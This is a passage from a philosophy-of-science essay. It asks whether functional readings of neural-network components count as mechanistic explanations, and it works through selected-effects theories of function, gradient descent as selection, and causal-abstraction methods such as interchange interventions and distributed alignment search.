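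Mechanists can still reply that an answer can be complete without our having good reason to believe it, and Sternberg's response-time data left some alternatives open. He could rule out simultaneous comparisons that took independent amounts of time, but not simultaneous comparisons that slowed one another down. Evidence about the brain might help rule those out. He also wondered why anyone would keep searching after a match, and his suggestion that registering a match might be slow and might interrupt the search was already a guess about the mechanism.

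This supports the claim that psychologists should look at the parts to find out whether their analyses are true, but not the claim that those analyses were descriptions of parts all along. *The Distinctness Question* makes this objection to Piccinini and Craver, saying that they defend a thesis about what psychologists' theories *are* with reasons about how psychologists *ought* to support them. It says a better defence would be to show that psychologists have over time replaced functional terms in their explanations with terms for neural structures.

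### Whether tasks depend on mechanisms

Rumana thinks a better way to keep the two kinds of explanation apart is to look at the task instead of the parts. Sternberg's instructions made it correct to pull one lever if the test digit was in the series and the other if it wasn't. On Rumana's account, this is a fact about the situation and what the instructions mean. It would hold whatever went on in the participants' heads, even if they all answered wrongly. A functional analysis explains how people's responses come to satisfy these conditions, and that requires describing the task as well as the mechanism.

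More exactly, it requires a match between the two. Rumana describes both as chains of five steps:

| The task | The participant |
|---|---|
| marks form digits | encodes the marks |
| digits stand for numbers | represents the numbers |
| the test number is, or isn't, in the series | identifies whether it is |
| this makes one lever's proposition true | reaches a verdict |
| this makes pulling that lever correct | pulls a lever |

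Each step in the participant must "register" the corresponding element of the task as well as match its place in the order, because any two chains of five steps match in order. The participant's steps can contain more detail than the task does. For instance, the task doesn't require people to search the whole series, since stopping at a match would give the same answers.

Many philosophers of science would reject this picture of tasks. They might say that a task is just what some mechanism does, or what natural selection favoured it for doing. Then a task adds nothing beyond the mechanism, and Piccinini and Craver's argument holds for single events. Rumana doesn't claim to refute this alternative, and concludes only that if tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation. The weakest point is registration. Rumana suggests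 that a part registers an element of the task when the part satisfies a constraint that the element puts on the whole mechanism, but doesn't develop this in detail.

For neural networks, the independent view of tasks has some appeal. In the comparison task, (1,0,0,1) counts as "same" regardless of what any network answers, and this fact isn't in the weights. The first two networks disagree on (2,1,1,0), and we couldn't find out which answer is wrong by studying their weights. Somebody has to decide what the task is for numbers other than 0 and 1.

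Even if the whole task is independent of the network, the subtask of checking the first pair seems to exist only because this network divides the work in this way. Another network could get the same correct answers by counting the 1s. Rumana's account doesn't provide a standard for the parts either. Rumana says that if a part stops registering its element and the system fails, it doesn't follow that the part is at fault, and that there is no such thing as "mis-registration". We can therefore say that a network with H₂ stuck at 0 gets (0,1,0,0) wrong, but we need a further standard to attribute the mistake to H₂.

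### What a sketch of a network could leave out

Several philosophers have taken the mechanists' side about artificial networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that much research on explaining AI examines systems one piece at a time and so fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. They think safety requires that understanding, and that researchers should seek it with the coordinated strategies life scientists use to discover mechanisms. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes these strategies as decomposition (dividing up the system), localisation (finding which components do what) and recomposition (showing how the components work together). Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as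 requiring explanations that are causal-mechanistic as well as falsifiable.

In neuroscience, a mechanism sketch has gaps because nobody has yet found or measured the missing parts. In a neural network, however, we can read every weight and record every activation. If a complete mechanistic explanation were just a complete list of parts and connections, researchers would have nothing left to discover once training finished.

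By Craver's standard, the bare list of weights is also a sketch, because he counts an activity as fully integrated into a mechanism only when we have all three descriptions of it. The weights give us the isolated and constitutive descriptions of every neuron, but not the third, which is the neuron's role. Interpretability researchers therefore have the opposite problem from psychologists, who tend to know the roles but not the parts.

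We can use the weights to work out some of what the list leaves out. The list has a separate line for each neuron and doesn't show that H₁ and H₂ belong together, but we can discover this by noticing that their outgoing weights are identical, or by swapping neurons. Doing the same for billions of weights is far harder. It also isn't obvious how to divide a network into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams et al., 2025) treats this as an open problem, and there may be more than one good way to do it.

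Functional readings can also have gaps of the more familiar kind. According to Craver, scientists often cover a gap in a sketch with a filler term such as "activate" or "inhibit". In interpretability, "detects", "copies" and "represents" can be filler terms too. A researcher who says that an attention head copies a name may know where the copying happens but not how the head's weights produce it. The reading of H₁ and H₂ has no gap of this kind, because we can replace the word "check" with two subtractions and a rule about negative numbers.

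Piccinini and Craver wanted structural details to fill the gaps in a functional description, and in a brain these would include the sizes, shapes and locations of cells. An artificial neuron has no size or shape that matters, and the same network can run on different chips. To complete the reading of H₁ and H₂, we add arithmetic, which describes what smaller parts do. A defender of Cummins could call this more functional analysis, and a mechanist could call it a description of the mechanism. Craver holds that whether something counts as a role or as what fills it depends on the level we start from. So for networks, the two sides disagree more about what to call a finished explanation than about what it would contain.

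The exception is the choice of what to explain, which studying the weights cannot settle. Any interpretation of K₃ and K₄, whether it assigns them a role or denies them one, is incomplete until it specifies which inputs belong to the task.

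## The view that training history fixes what a component is for

The inputs that belong to a trained network's task are most obviously those of the kind in its training data. Some philosophers think a thing's history also determines what its parts are for. On their view, an item's function is the effect for which some process selected it, so to learn what a unit is for, we have to ask how it came to be there as well as what it does now. Cummins rejected this link between function and origin when he denied that functions explain why things are there.

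### Functions as selected effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces the view to Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Ruth Millikan tied functions to natural selection in 1984. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) likewise takes a trait's proper function to be the effect for which natural selection selected it. For example, zebras' stripes may both deter biting flies and entertain tourists, but if zebras have stripes because stripes deterred flies, only deterring flies is a function of the stripes.

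Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons to accept a selected effects theory. The theory distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It makes sense of biologists who cite a function to explain why a trait exists. And it allows an item to have a function it can't perform, as a broken arm does.

The selected-effects view is attractive here mainly because it distinguishes performing a subtask badly from not having that subtask. A heart with a hole in its inner wall may circulate too little blood to keep its owner alive. By Cummins's definition, such a heart lacks the function of circulating enough blood. On the selected-effects view, it has the function but fails to perform it, because natural selection favored earlier hearts for circulating blood. A similar distinction would help someone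 decide whether an inactive neuron is broken or just irrelevant.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

Applying the view to neural networks requires training to be the right sort of process. The usual method is *gradient descent*, which repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on some examples and compute its *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones.
2. Work out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly.
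3. Move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the new w is w − η × slope, where η sets the size of the step.

Suppose H₂'s weight on x₂ in the worked network is a instead of 1, and the desired output for "different" is 0.01. On (0,1,0,0), if a is positive, H₂ is a and y is a − 0.99a = 0.01a. The squared-error loss is then (0.01a − 0.01)², and its slope is 0.0002(a − 1). At a = 0.5 the slope is −0.0001, so increasing a would lower the loss. If η is 1,000 (large because the outputs are tiny), one step raises a to 0.6, and further steps on this input take it closer to 1.

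The weight therefore ends up near 1 because of its effect on the network's answers, which resembles selection. In natural selection, however, animals with different traits actually live and compete, and some leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent calculates from a single network which small change would help, rather than running one network with a = 0.5 and another with a = 0.6 and keeping the better one.

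Garson argues that selection needn't involve reproduction. On this account, a trait's function is any activity that helped it to reproduce or persist better than alternatives within a population. The main example is competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. If a newborn kitten has one eye covered for its first few months, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Covering both eyes doesn't reduce the number that respond to both, so disuse alone can't explain the change. The active synapses seem to drive out the inactive ones, and Garson concludes that the survivors acquire the function of carrying visual information. Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are often active together, doesn't create functions on its own because it involves no competition.

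The population requirement is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't their function. According to Garson, the rocks don't form a population because one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's.

Parts of a neural network do affect each other's growth during training. Suppose an output is the sum of two weights, u and v, and should be 1. The push on each weight is proportional to 1 − u − v, so if u grows quickly, v gets a smaller push. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight lasts only if the error signal keeps restoring it. The effect is still milder than in the kitten, because this shrinkage makes u and v end up equal, rather than one eliminating the other.

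By Garson's definition, then, gradient descent is at best a doubtful case. Yet Garson's argument for including synapses was that the three reasons for the original theory apply to them too, and they seem to apply equally well here. We can explain why a is near 1 by citing its effect on the answers, distinguish that effect from accidental ones, and say that later damage prevents it. Someone persuaded by the argument might drop the population requirement and exclude the rocks in another way, perhaps by requiring a process that adjusts an item according to its effects. (Garson offers the theory only for biological functions, so it doesn't settle the matter for artefacts.)

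However, feedback would have to mean more than Wright's two conditions. If a is negative, H₂ outputs 0 on all sixteen inputs, so the slope for each of its weights is 0 and this kind of training doesn't change them. H₂ keeps its weights because it outputs 0, and it outputs 0 because of those weights. Wright's conditions therefore seem to give it the function of outputting 0, although this doesn't help the network. A better condition is that the effect must have helped to lower the loss.

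Another possibility is that gradient descent is selection to some degree. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, discusses John Matthewson's argument that natural selection comes in degrees, whereas functions don't appear to. If that is right, calling gradient descent "partly selection" doesn't settle whether H₂ has a function.

Millikan's theory offers a way around the problem. She held that a mechanism whose function is to adapt an organism to new circumstances can pass on "derived" functions to what it produces. People designed gradient descent to lower the loss, so its products may have derived functions even if gradient descent isn't a form of selection. By itself, though, this would give every unit the same function of helping to lower the loss, and wouldn't identify which unit checks the first pair.

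### Functions in trained models

Nicholas Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) fits trained networks more easily, because it counts learning as a source of functions in its own right. Shea calls an outcome a *task function* of a system if the system produces it robustly, over a range of inputs and conditions, and if it has the right sort of origin, which can be natural selection, learning from feedback, a contribution to the organism's own survival, or deliberate design. Training against a loss looks like a clear case of learning from feedback, and it doesn't require a population.

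Shea attributes task functions to the behavior of the whole system. To find out what an internal part represents, he asks which of its relations to the world explain how the system performs the task. A trained network's history would therefore determine which answers are right, but which part performs which subtask would depend on how the network works now. This division seems sensible, though it leaves much of the earlier disagreement about functional analysis unresolved.

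In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply historical theories to language models to ask whether a model's internal states can be about the world when its training data is text. Their standard biological example is edge-detecting neurons in the visual cortex. The function of these neurons is to detect edges because natural selection favoured them for it, so they malfunction, and thereby misrepresent, when they respond to an edge that isn't there, as in some optical illusions.

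For language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière think it "less clear" that training involves the relevant kind of selection. They suggest that it arguably does, at least as much as for other artefacts, since people make many choices in designing them. Citing Patrick Butlin, they think the more important question is whether the model's history relates it to the right things. Training a model to predict the next token gives it a standard of success that concerns only text. They answer that developers usually train the model further on human judgements of its outputs, including whether they are true. A false answer then counts as a failure by a standard that depends on the world.

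In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that internal states which help a model give true answers persist through this extra training because they carry useful information. This is plausible in general but hard to establish for any particular state. The extra training might leave a state unchanged and alter only how later layers use it. The model's score would improve in either case, so we can't infer from the score why that state survived.

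Even a full record of training might not settle which subtask a component is for. On inputs of 0 and 1, "the first pair differs" and "the gap between x₁ and x₂ is 1" are always true together, so training on those inputs can't have favoured H₁ and H₂ for signalling one and not the other. Yet on (2,0,1,0) the first description is true and the second is false. A researcher who wants to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs can't easily set this problem aside, although Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about exactly what a state represents misguided when we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations.

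### Two test cases

Suppose a unit helped the network early in training, but then a better one took over, and the first no longer affects any output. On Cummins's account, the first unit now has no function, because it plays no part in explaining what the network can do. If selection at any time in the past is enough to give a unit a function, the first unit still has its old function and is failing to perform it. That seems a poor description, since the network no longer depends on the unit.

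Biologists have the same difficulty with feathers, which might have spread because of mating displays and persisted because of flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Godfrey-Smith's solution, a "modern history" theory on which a trait's function depends on recent selection. The leftover unit would then have lost its function. Critics complain that it is vague when a trait gains or loses a function. This would be easier to settle for a network if someone had saved copies throughout training, because we could look for the point at which the unit stopped affecting the loss.

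The second case is a neuron whose random starting weights happen to make it compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), as H₁ does. Before training, the later weights are random too, so the neuron probably isn't helping the network do anything. Suppose training then adjusts the later layers to use this neuron but leaves its own incoming weights unchanged. Biologists call it "exaptation" when an existing trait is recruited for a new use. The table shows what follows from each account, assuming for the historical ones that gradient descent can confer functions.

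| Account | Leftover unit | Lucky unit before training | Lucky unit once later layers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins | no function | no function in comparing the pairs | has a function |
| Selection at any time | has its old function | no function | has one if training kept it for that effect |
| Recent selection | no function | no function | has one if training kept it for that effect |
| Shea | plays no part in the task | plays no part in the task | may represent something, if this explains the network's success |

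The accounts differ most over an extreme version of the lucky unit. Imagine that a network's random starting weights all happened to match those of a fully trained network. The two networks would respond identically to every input and every intervention, but on a historical account only the trained one would have parts with functions. An interpretability researcher would explain both networks in the same way, and it's hard to see what that explanation would be missing. History seems unnecessary for explaining how a network works, although it may help to explain why the network is built that way and what counts as a mistake. Garson allows for this by accepting that biologists sometimes use "function" in Cummins's sense.

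### Malfunction without history

History provides a weaker standard for malfunction in networks than in hearts. A heart deformed from birth can count as malfunctioning because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood. But a network that comes out of training with H₂ already stuck at 0 is a problem for the historical view, as it was for Craver's. If H₂ never helped lower the loss, it has no selected effect that it could fail to produce. On the historical view, H₂ can still count as broken if the damage happened after training, or perhaps if the network began as a copy of one in which H₂ worked.

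Defenders of Cummins can also reply that malfunction doesn't require history. Critics usually argue that a part must be able to do F to have the function of doing F, so a broken part would lack that function. But what a part can do depends on the conditions. A failing heart can't pump efficiently under ordinary conditions but may be able to with medication. The circulatory system then needs the medication to work efficiently too, so the heart's capacity still helps explain the system's capacity. On this view, a part is dysfunctional when the system depends on it in the usual way but the part needs extra help to do its job.

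This works fairly well for H₂. Restoring its weight on x₂ to 1 would let it signal that the second digit is larger, and the whole network would then compare the pairs correctly. We can use the explanation of the working network to find where the damaged one goes wrong, whatever its history.

On this reply, we still have to choose which conditions are normal, and we could base that choice on history, statistics or the designers' intentions. We also have to limit what counts as help. With enough changes to its weights, almost any neuron in the same layer could do H₂'s job, and we wouldn't want to call them all broken versions of H₂. This problem comes up less often with hearts because medication can't make a kidney pump blood.

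### When a unit can misrepresent

Misrepresentation raises a related problem about which algorithm to attribute to a network. Geiger and colleagues adopt Jacqueline Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of being wrong. They imagine a network that almost fits the three-step algorithm, except that one mismatched pair puts it into the state that normally goes with a match, and it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that part of the network misrepresents the pair as matching. But a second algorithm, with an exception for that pair, would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the part has done exactly what it should.

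So a unit can misrepresent only if we prefer a simpler, less exact algorithm to one that reproduces every error. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to prefer the simpler one. It may be more useful for prediction, or the larger system may tend to correct the wrong answer, which would make the simpler algorithm an ideal towards which the network moves.

Simplicity doesn't always favour the algorithm we had in mind. With H₂ stuck at 0, H₁ and H₂ are equal exactly when x₁ is no larger than x₂. The damaged network fits an algorithm that checks whether the first digit is no larger than the second, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the results. This algorithm is about as simple as the original and correctly predicts all sixteen of the damaged network's answers, whereas the original is wrong on the four inputs beginning with (0,1). To say that H₂ is malfunctioning,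 we need some other reason to prefer the original.

Training could provide that reason, since those four answers count as errors there. But if H₂ is stuck because its weight on x₂ is negative, no correction reaches H₂. The error signal shows that the network's answers are wrong, but not that H₂ is the neuron that should change.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, avoids the difficulty by not requiring representations to be capable of error. Shea links correct representation to successful behaviour and incorrect representation to failure, but Yetman thinks the link is too loose to support such a requirement. Someone who misuses an accurate map of Toronto will get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can manage with a map that has only the highways right. These cases give us good reason not to judge whether a unit is sound by whether the network's answer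 is right. They don't show that we can do without a standard of correctness, because we relied on one in calling the first map accurate.

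## The view that a subtask claim is a claim about interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a network implements an algorithm when changing parts of the network has the same effects as changing the corresponding steps of the algorithm. The claim that H₁ and H₂ check whether the first pair matches is then a prediction about what would happen if somebody changed those two neurons. Unlike historical accounts, which look for a standard of correctness in how a unit came about, this definition does not depend on a network's history. So if a network got its weights by luck, its parts would perform the same subtasks as those of a trained network with identical weights.

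### Why a rock doesn't run every program

This view grew out of a debate about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. One answer is that an object runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states so that they occur in the right order. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1988 that, by this standard, every rock runs every program of a certain simple kind. One such program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and its states in the other minutes "B". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the program does, and we can label its states to fit any other program of this kind in the same way.

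Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the match has to cover what would have happened as well as what did happen. If conditions around the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that we hadn't labelled. If the program has instructions for states that never came up in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to those instructions.

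Chalmers found that this reply isn't enough. Suppose a device outputs 0 for every number it receives, and a program tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the device also has a dial and records its inputs, it has a different physical state for every history of inputs. We can then label those states so that the device counts as running the prime-testing program, even under the stricter rule.

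Chalmers's solution was to describe a program's state as a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and to require a distinct region of the object for each one. The components must be able to vary independently, and every combination of them must lead to the right next combination. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) says that an object implements a computation when its causal structure "mirrors the formal structure of the computation". The definition doesn't mention what any state means. It allows one object to implement several computations at once, though whether it implements a given one is an objective matter.

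Chalmers worried that requiring distinct regions might be too strict, because a computer can move a stored value to wherever it has free space. But without requiring some independence, the list of components would constrain the object no more than a single unstructured state does. The same issue arises in neural networks, where one neuron often contributes to several things at once.

### Matching interventions

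Geiger, Harding and Icard describe both the network and the algorithm as *causal models*. A causal model M = (V, F) consists of a set V of variables, each with its possible values, and a set F of rules, one for each variable, that give its value from the values of others. The worked network has thirteen variables: four inputs, eight hidden neurons and the output. The three-step algorithm has seven. A₁ to A₄ are the digits, B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair, and C is 1 ("same") if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 ("different") otherwise. Run(M) is the complete set of values we get by working through the rules in order.

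A *hard intervention* replaces the rules for some variables with constants. For example, if we fix B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, so C depends only on the first pair. We write M_i for the model after intervention i. Supplying an input is also an intervention, since it fixes the input variables.

To compare a low-level model ℒ, such as the network, with a high-level model ℋ, such as the algorithm, we need two translations. One, τ, turns values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The models match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

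τ(Run(ℒ_i)) = Run(ℋ_ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. The two results should be the same.

This condition alone allows τ to make each of the algorithm's variables depend on the whole network. *Constructive abstraction* also requires us to build τ piece by piece. Each variable X of the algorithm gets its own set of network variables, Π_X, and a rule π_X for reading X's value from that set. These sets can't overlap. For the first pair, Π_B₁ is {H₁, H₂}, and π_B₁(h₁, h₂) is 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* shows that any such simplification can be done with three operations. Here we ignore K₁ to K₄, treat H₁ and H₂ as one variable, and merge its values (1,0) and (0,1), which both count as "differs".

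The rule for B₁ fails under some interventions. Suppose the second pair matches and we force H₁ and H₂ both to 5. They are equal, so the algorithm predicts "same", but y is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and the network outputs "different". This doesn't refute the reading, because the reading is a claim about a limited range of interventions. Constructive abstraction covers only values that the network's parts take on some input, and no input makes H₁ and H₂ both positive.

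### An intervention by hand

Interchange interventions stay within this range for H₁ and H₂, because the new activations come from a real run. The *source* is the input to that run, and the *base* is the input to the run being changed. Let the base be (1,0,1,1) and the source be (0,0,0,1), whose first pair matches.

| | Base run | Base run with the source's H₁ and H₂ |
|---|---|---|
| H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
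| K₁, K₂, K₃, K₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| y | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | different | same |
| Algorithm's B₁, B₂ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Algorithm's answer | different | same |

The network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The source input on its own also gets the answer "different", so the change can't come from just copying the source's answer into the base run.

With sixteen bases and sixteen sources, there are 256 such interventions on H₁ and H₂. After each swap, the later neurons receive what they would receive if the input were the source's first pair followed by the base's second pair. The network is right on every input, so it agrees with the algorithm on all 256 interventions. The proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree is called *interchange-intervention accuracy*, and here it is 100%.

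For comparison, suppose someone claimed that H₁ alone does the check. Take (0,1,1,1) as the base and (0,0,0,1) as the source again. H₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the network still outputs "different", while the algorithm's output would be "same". Over all 256 interventions, this claim scores 69%, compared with 50% for a swap that had no effect. The claim is wrong, even though its score could be mistaken for partial success. Its predictions are correct every time the source's first pair is (1,0) but only a quarter of the time when it is (0,1), a difference the average doesn't show.

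### When the parts are not sets of neurons

People designed the network in the worked example so that each step has its own neurons. Training usually spreads information across neurons, so a test that swaps whole neurons can fail even if the network runs the algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two binary digits and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons without ReLU, approximately

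h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each digit separately and then checks that both are 1. If h₁ stores the first digit, copying h₁ from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,1) should produce "true". But the total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false".

However, the activations of the two hidden neurons are the two digits rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. We can then swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, which gives a total of 1.88 and the answer "true". The network stored the digits separately, in two directions that each involve both neurons.

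Geiger, Harding and Icard call this kind of redescription a *translation*. It is a one-to-one change of variables, so it loses no information. On their definition, ℒ implements ℋ if ℋ is an *abstraction under translation* of ℒ, meaning that ℋ is a constructive abstraction of t(ℒ) for some translation t from an allowed class. This definition relaxes Chalmers's demand for separate regions but keeps a form of independence, because we can intervene on one translated variable without disturbing interventions on the others.

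Whether a circuit counts as performing a subtask can depend on which translations we allow between the circuit and an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the comparison task with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four digits, and the output copies D₂. We can still translate this circuit into the three-step algorithm by letting B₁ be D₁ and B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. But to set B₁ to "match", we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it computes whether the second pair matches.

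It seems odd to say that this circuit uses the result of checking the first pair when we have to rebuild D₂ to make that result matter. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. The problem gets worse if there is no limit on translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network then implements any algorithm. In practice, researchers mostly allow only linear translations, such as rotations.

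### Searching for the right rotation

There are infinitely many ways to rotate a layer, so researchers need a way to find a good one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, which works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network, a variable of the algorithm and a number k of dimensions to assign to it.
2. Pair base inputs with source inputs. Label each pair with the answer the algorithm gives on the base when the variable has its value from the source.
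3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both sets of activations with a matrix R. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and rotate back.
4. Let the network run on to its output and compare that with the label. Use gradient descent to adjust R, and leave the network's own weights alone.

For one source, the new activations of the layer are

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source),

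where P₁ keeps the k chosen coordinates and P₀ keeps the rest. The final score is again interchange-intervention accuracy.

In the worked network, one dimension would be enough for the first pair. Rotating H₁ and H₂ by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, (H₁ + H₂)/√2 and (H₁ − H₂)/√2. Later neurons receive only the sum, so we can swap the first coordinate and leave the second alone. If the base has activations (1,0) and the source (0,0), the result is H₁ = 0.5 and H₂ = −0.5. The sum is 0, as it should be for a match, and the answer changes correctly. But ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no input could produce this combination, even though each rotated coordinate has a value it takes on some input.

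Researchers still use the method, with some changes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, saves computation by learning only k directions instead of a full rotation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation, so researchers don't have to try each k by hand.

### What the search found in a trained network

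Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer network that had learned the comparison task from examples. The objects were random vectors instead of digits, and the network was right every time, even on objects that hadn't appeared in training. They tested the three-step algorithm against two other algorithms that also solve the task perfectly. One stores only whether the first pair matches, and the other stores only the identity of the first object. Both compute the rest in a single final step.

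The table gives the best interchange-intervention accuracy for each layer. A score of about 0.50 is chance.

| Algorithm and kind of part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations, after a learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Both relations, best neuron groups from a direct search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both relations, neuron groups closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
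| First relation only, after a learned rotation | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| First object's identity, after a learned rotation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

They found no good match between the algorithm and groups of neurons, but found a perfect one after rotating the first layer. The high score for the first relation alone is consistent with this, because a network that checks both pairs also checks the first.

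The perfect score came from using eight dimensions for each relation in a layer of sixteen neurons, so the two subspaces filled the whole layer. Two dimensions for each relation gave 0.97, and one gave 0.88. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three runs and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the data they used to learn the rotation.

They also ran the search on networks with random weights, which performed at chance, to test whether the search alone could create a match. It couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen-number input, because a large random layer has many more directions to search. The trained networks had only sixteen or thirty-two neurons per layer, so the result for small networks is good evidence that the search alone didn't produce their scores.

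The evidence against neuron groups is weaker. The direct search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons, although the order of neurons in a layer like this is arbitrary. It must have missed better groups, since the ones closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73 and the best it found scored 0.60. A computer could check all 12,870 ways to split the sixteen neurons into one group of eight for each relation. The experiment shows that a rotation works very well, but it doesn't quite rule out that some grouping of neurons would too.

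Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the part for the first relation stored the relation itself or stored the two objects for later layers to compare. They learned a second rotation inside that subspace and looked for a smaller part that carried the first object's identity. The scores were 0.50 and 0.51, so they found no sign of such a part.

The same test gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each example differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". At the ninth layer, the model perfectly matched an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. But the subspace for entailment split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98. The subspace held the two words, and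 the model may not have compared them yet.

A perfect score can therefore overstate what a unit has done. If the hidden layer of the worked network only copied x₁ and x₂, and later layers compared them, swapping the copies would have the same effect on the answer as swapping H₁ and H₂ does now. H₁ and H₂ do more than copy the digits, because their activations are the same on (0,0) as on (1,1), so later layers cannot recover the digits from them.

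### A coarser causal claim

*Causal Abstraction* says that a network's weights don't give people an understanding of the principles behind its behaviour. On the interventionist view, a functional reading provides this understanding through a causal claim at a coarser level of detail.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives an example of why grain matters. Suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, it would be misleading to say that the worked network answers "different" on (1,0,1,1) because H₁ is 1, since it also answers "different" on (0,1,1,1), where H₁ is 0 and H₂ is 1. The better explanation is that the first pair differs, because the answer would change if that pair matched.

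On this view, both sides of the dispute over functional and mechanistic explanation are partly right. A functional reading concerns the parts of a system and their effects, as Piccinini and Craver held, but it can be complete without every detail of those parts, as their critics held. The three-step algorithm is also a constructive abstraction of the network that uses G₁ and G₂, although the rule for reading a match is instead that G₁ equals 2G₂.

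On this view, a functional reading can also be false even when the network gets every answer right. In the network that adds up all four digits, the hidden neurons have the same activations for (1,1,0,0) as for (1,0,1,0), so copying their activations from either input must have the same effect. Under the algorithm, the two copies should have opposite effects, and no rotation of the layer can remove this mismatch.

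The view is less informative about malfunction. If H₂ is stuck at 0, interventions on the pair agree with the algorithm 75% of the time. The network therefore doesn't strictly implement the algorithm, but we can't tell from this score whether H₂ is broken.

Researchers also disagree about how much has to match. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, say there is no consensus on when to use each of several related definitions. They propose a stronger definition, which requires each rule of the algorithm to correspond to its own arrangement of low-level parts. This is closer to what a functional reading claims, but they leave open how often typical cases would meet it.

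Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good explanation also needs to predict what a system will do on new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm and can tell up from down, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. But an algorithm that a network implements on some inputs may not predict what the network does on others. The two networks that check each pair separately both agree with the algorithm on all 256 interventions on binary digits, but only the one with H₁ and H₂ still follows it on (2,1,1,0).

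## The view that single units are the wrong bearers of subtasks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked for the three-step algorithm in a trained network. They found a perfect match after rotating a layer, but no good match with the groups of neurons they tried. Some researchers think this is typical. They argue that we study neurons and attention heads because designers built networks out of them, but that there is no reason to expect training to give each one its own subtask. A stronger version of this view is that only a whole system has functions.

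### More features than neurons

The sceptics can start with the *polysemantic* neurons mentioned earlier, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe this as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled one.

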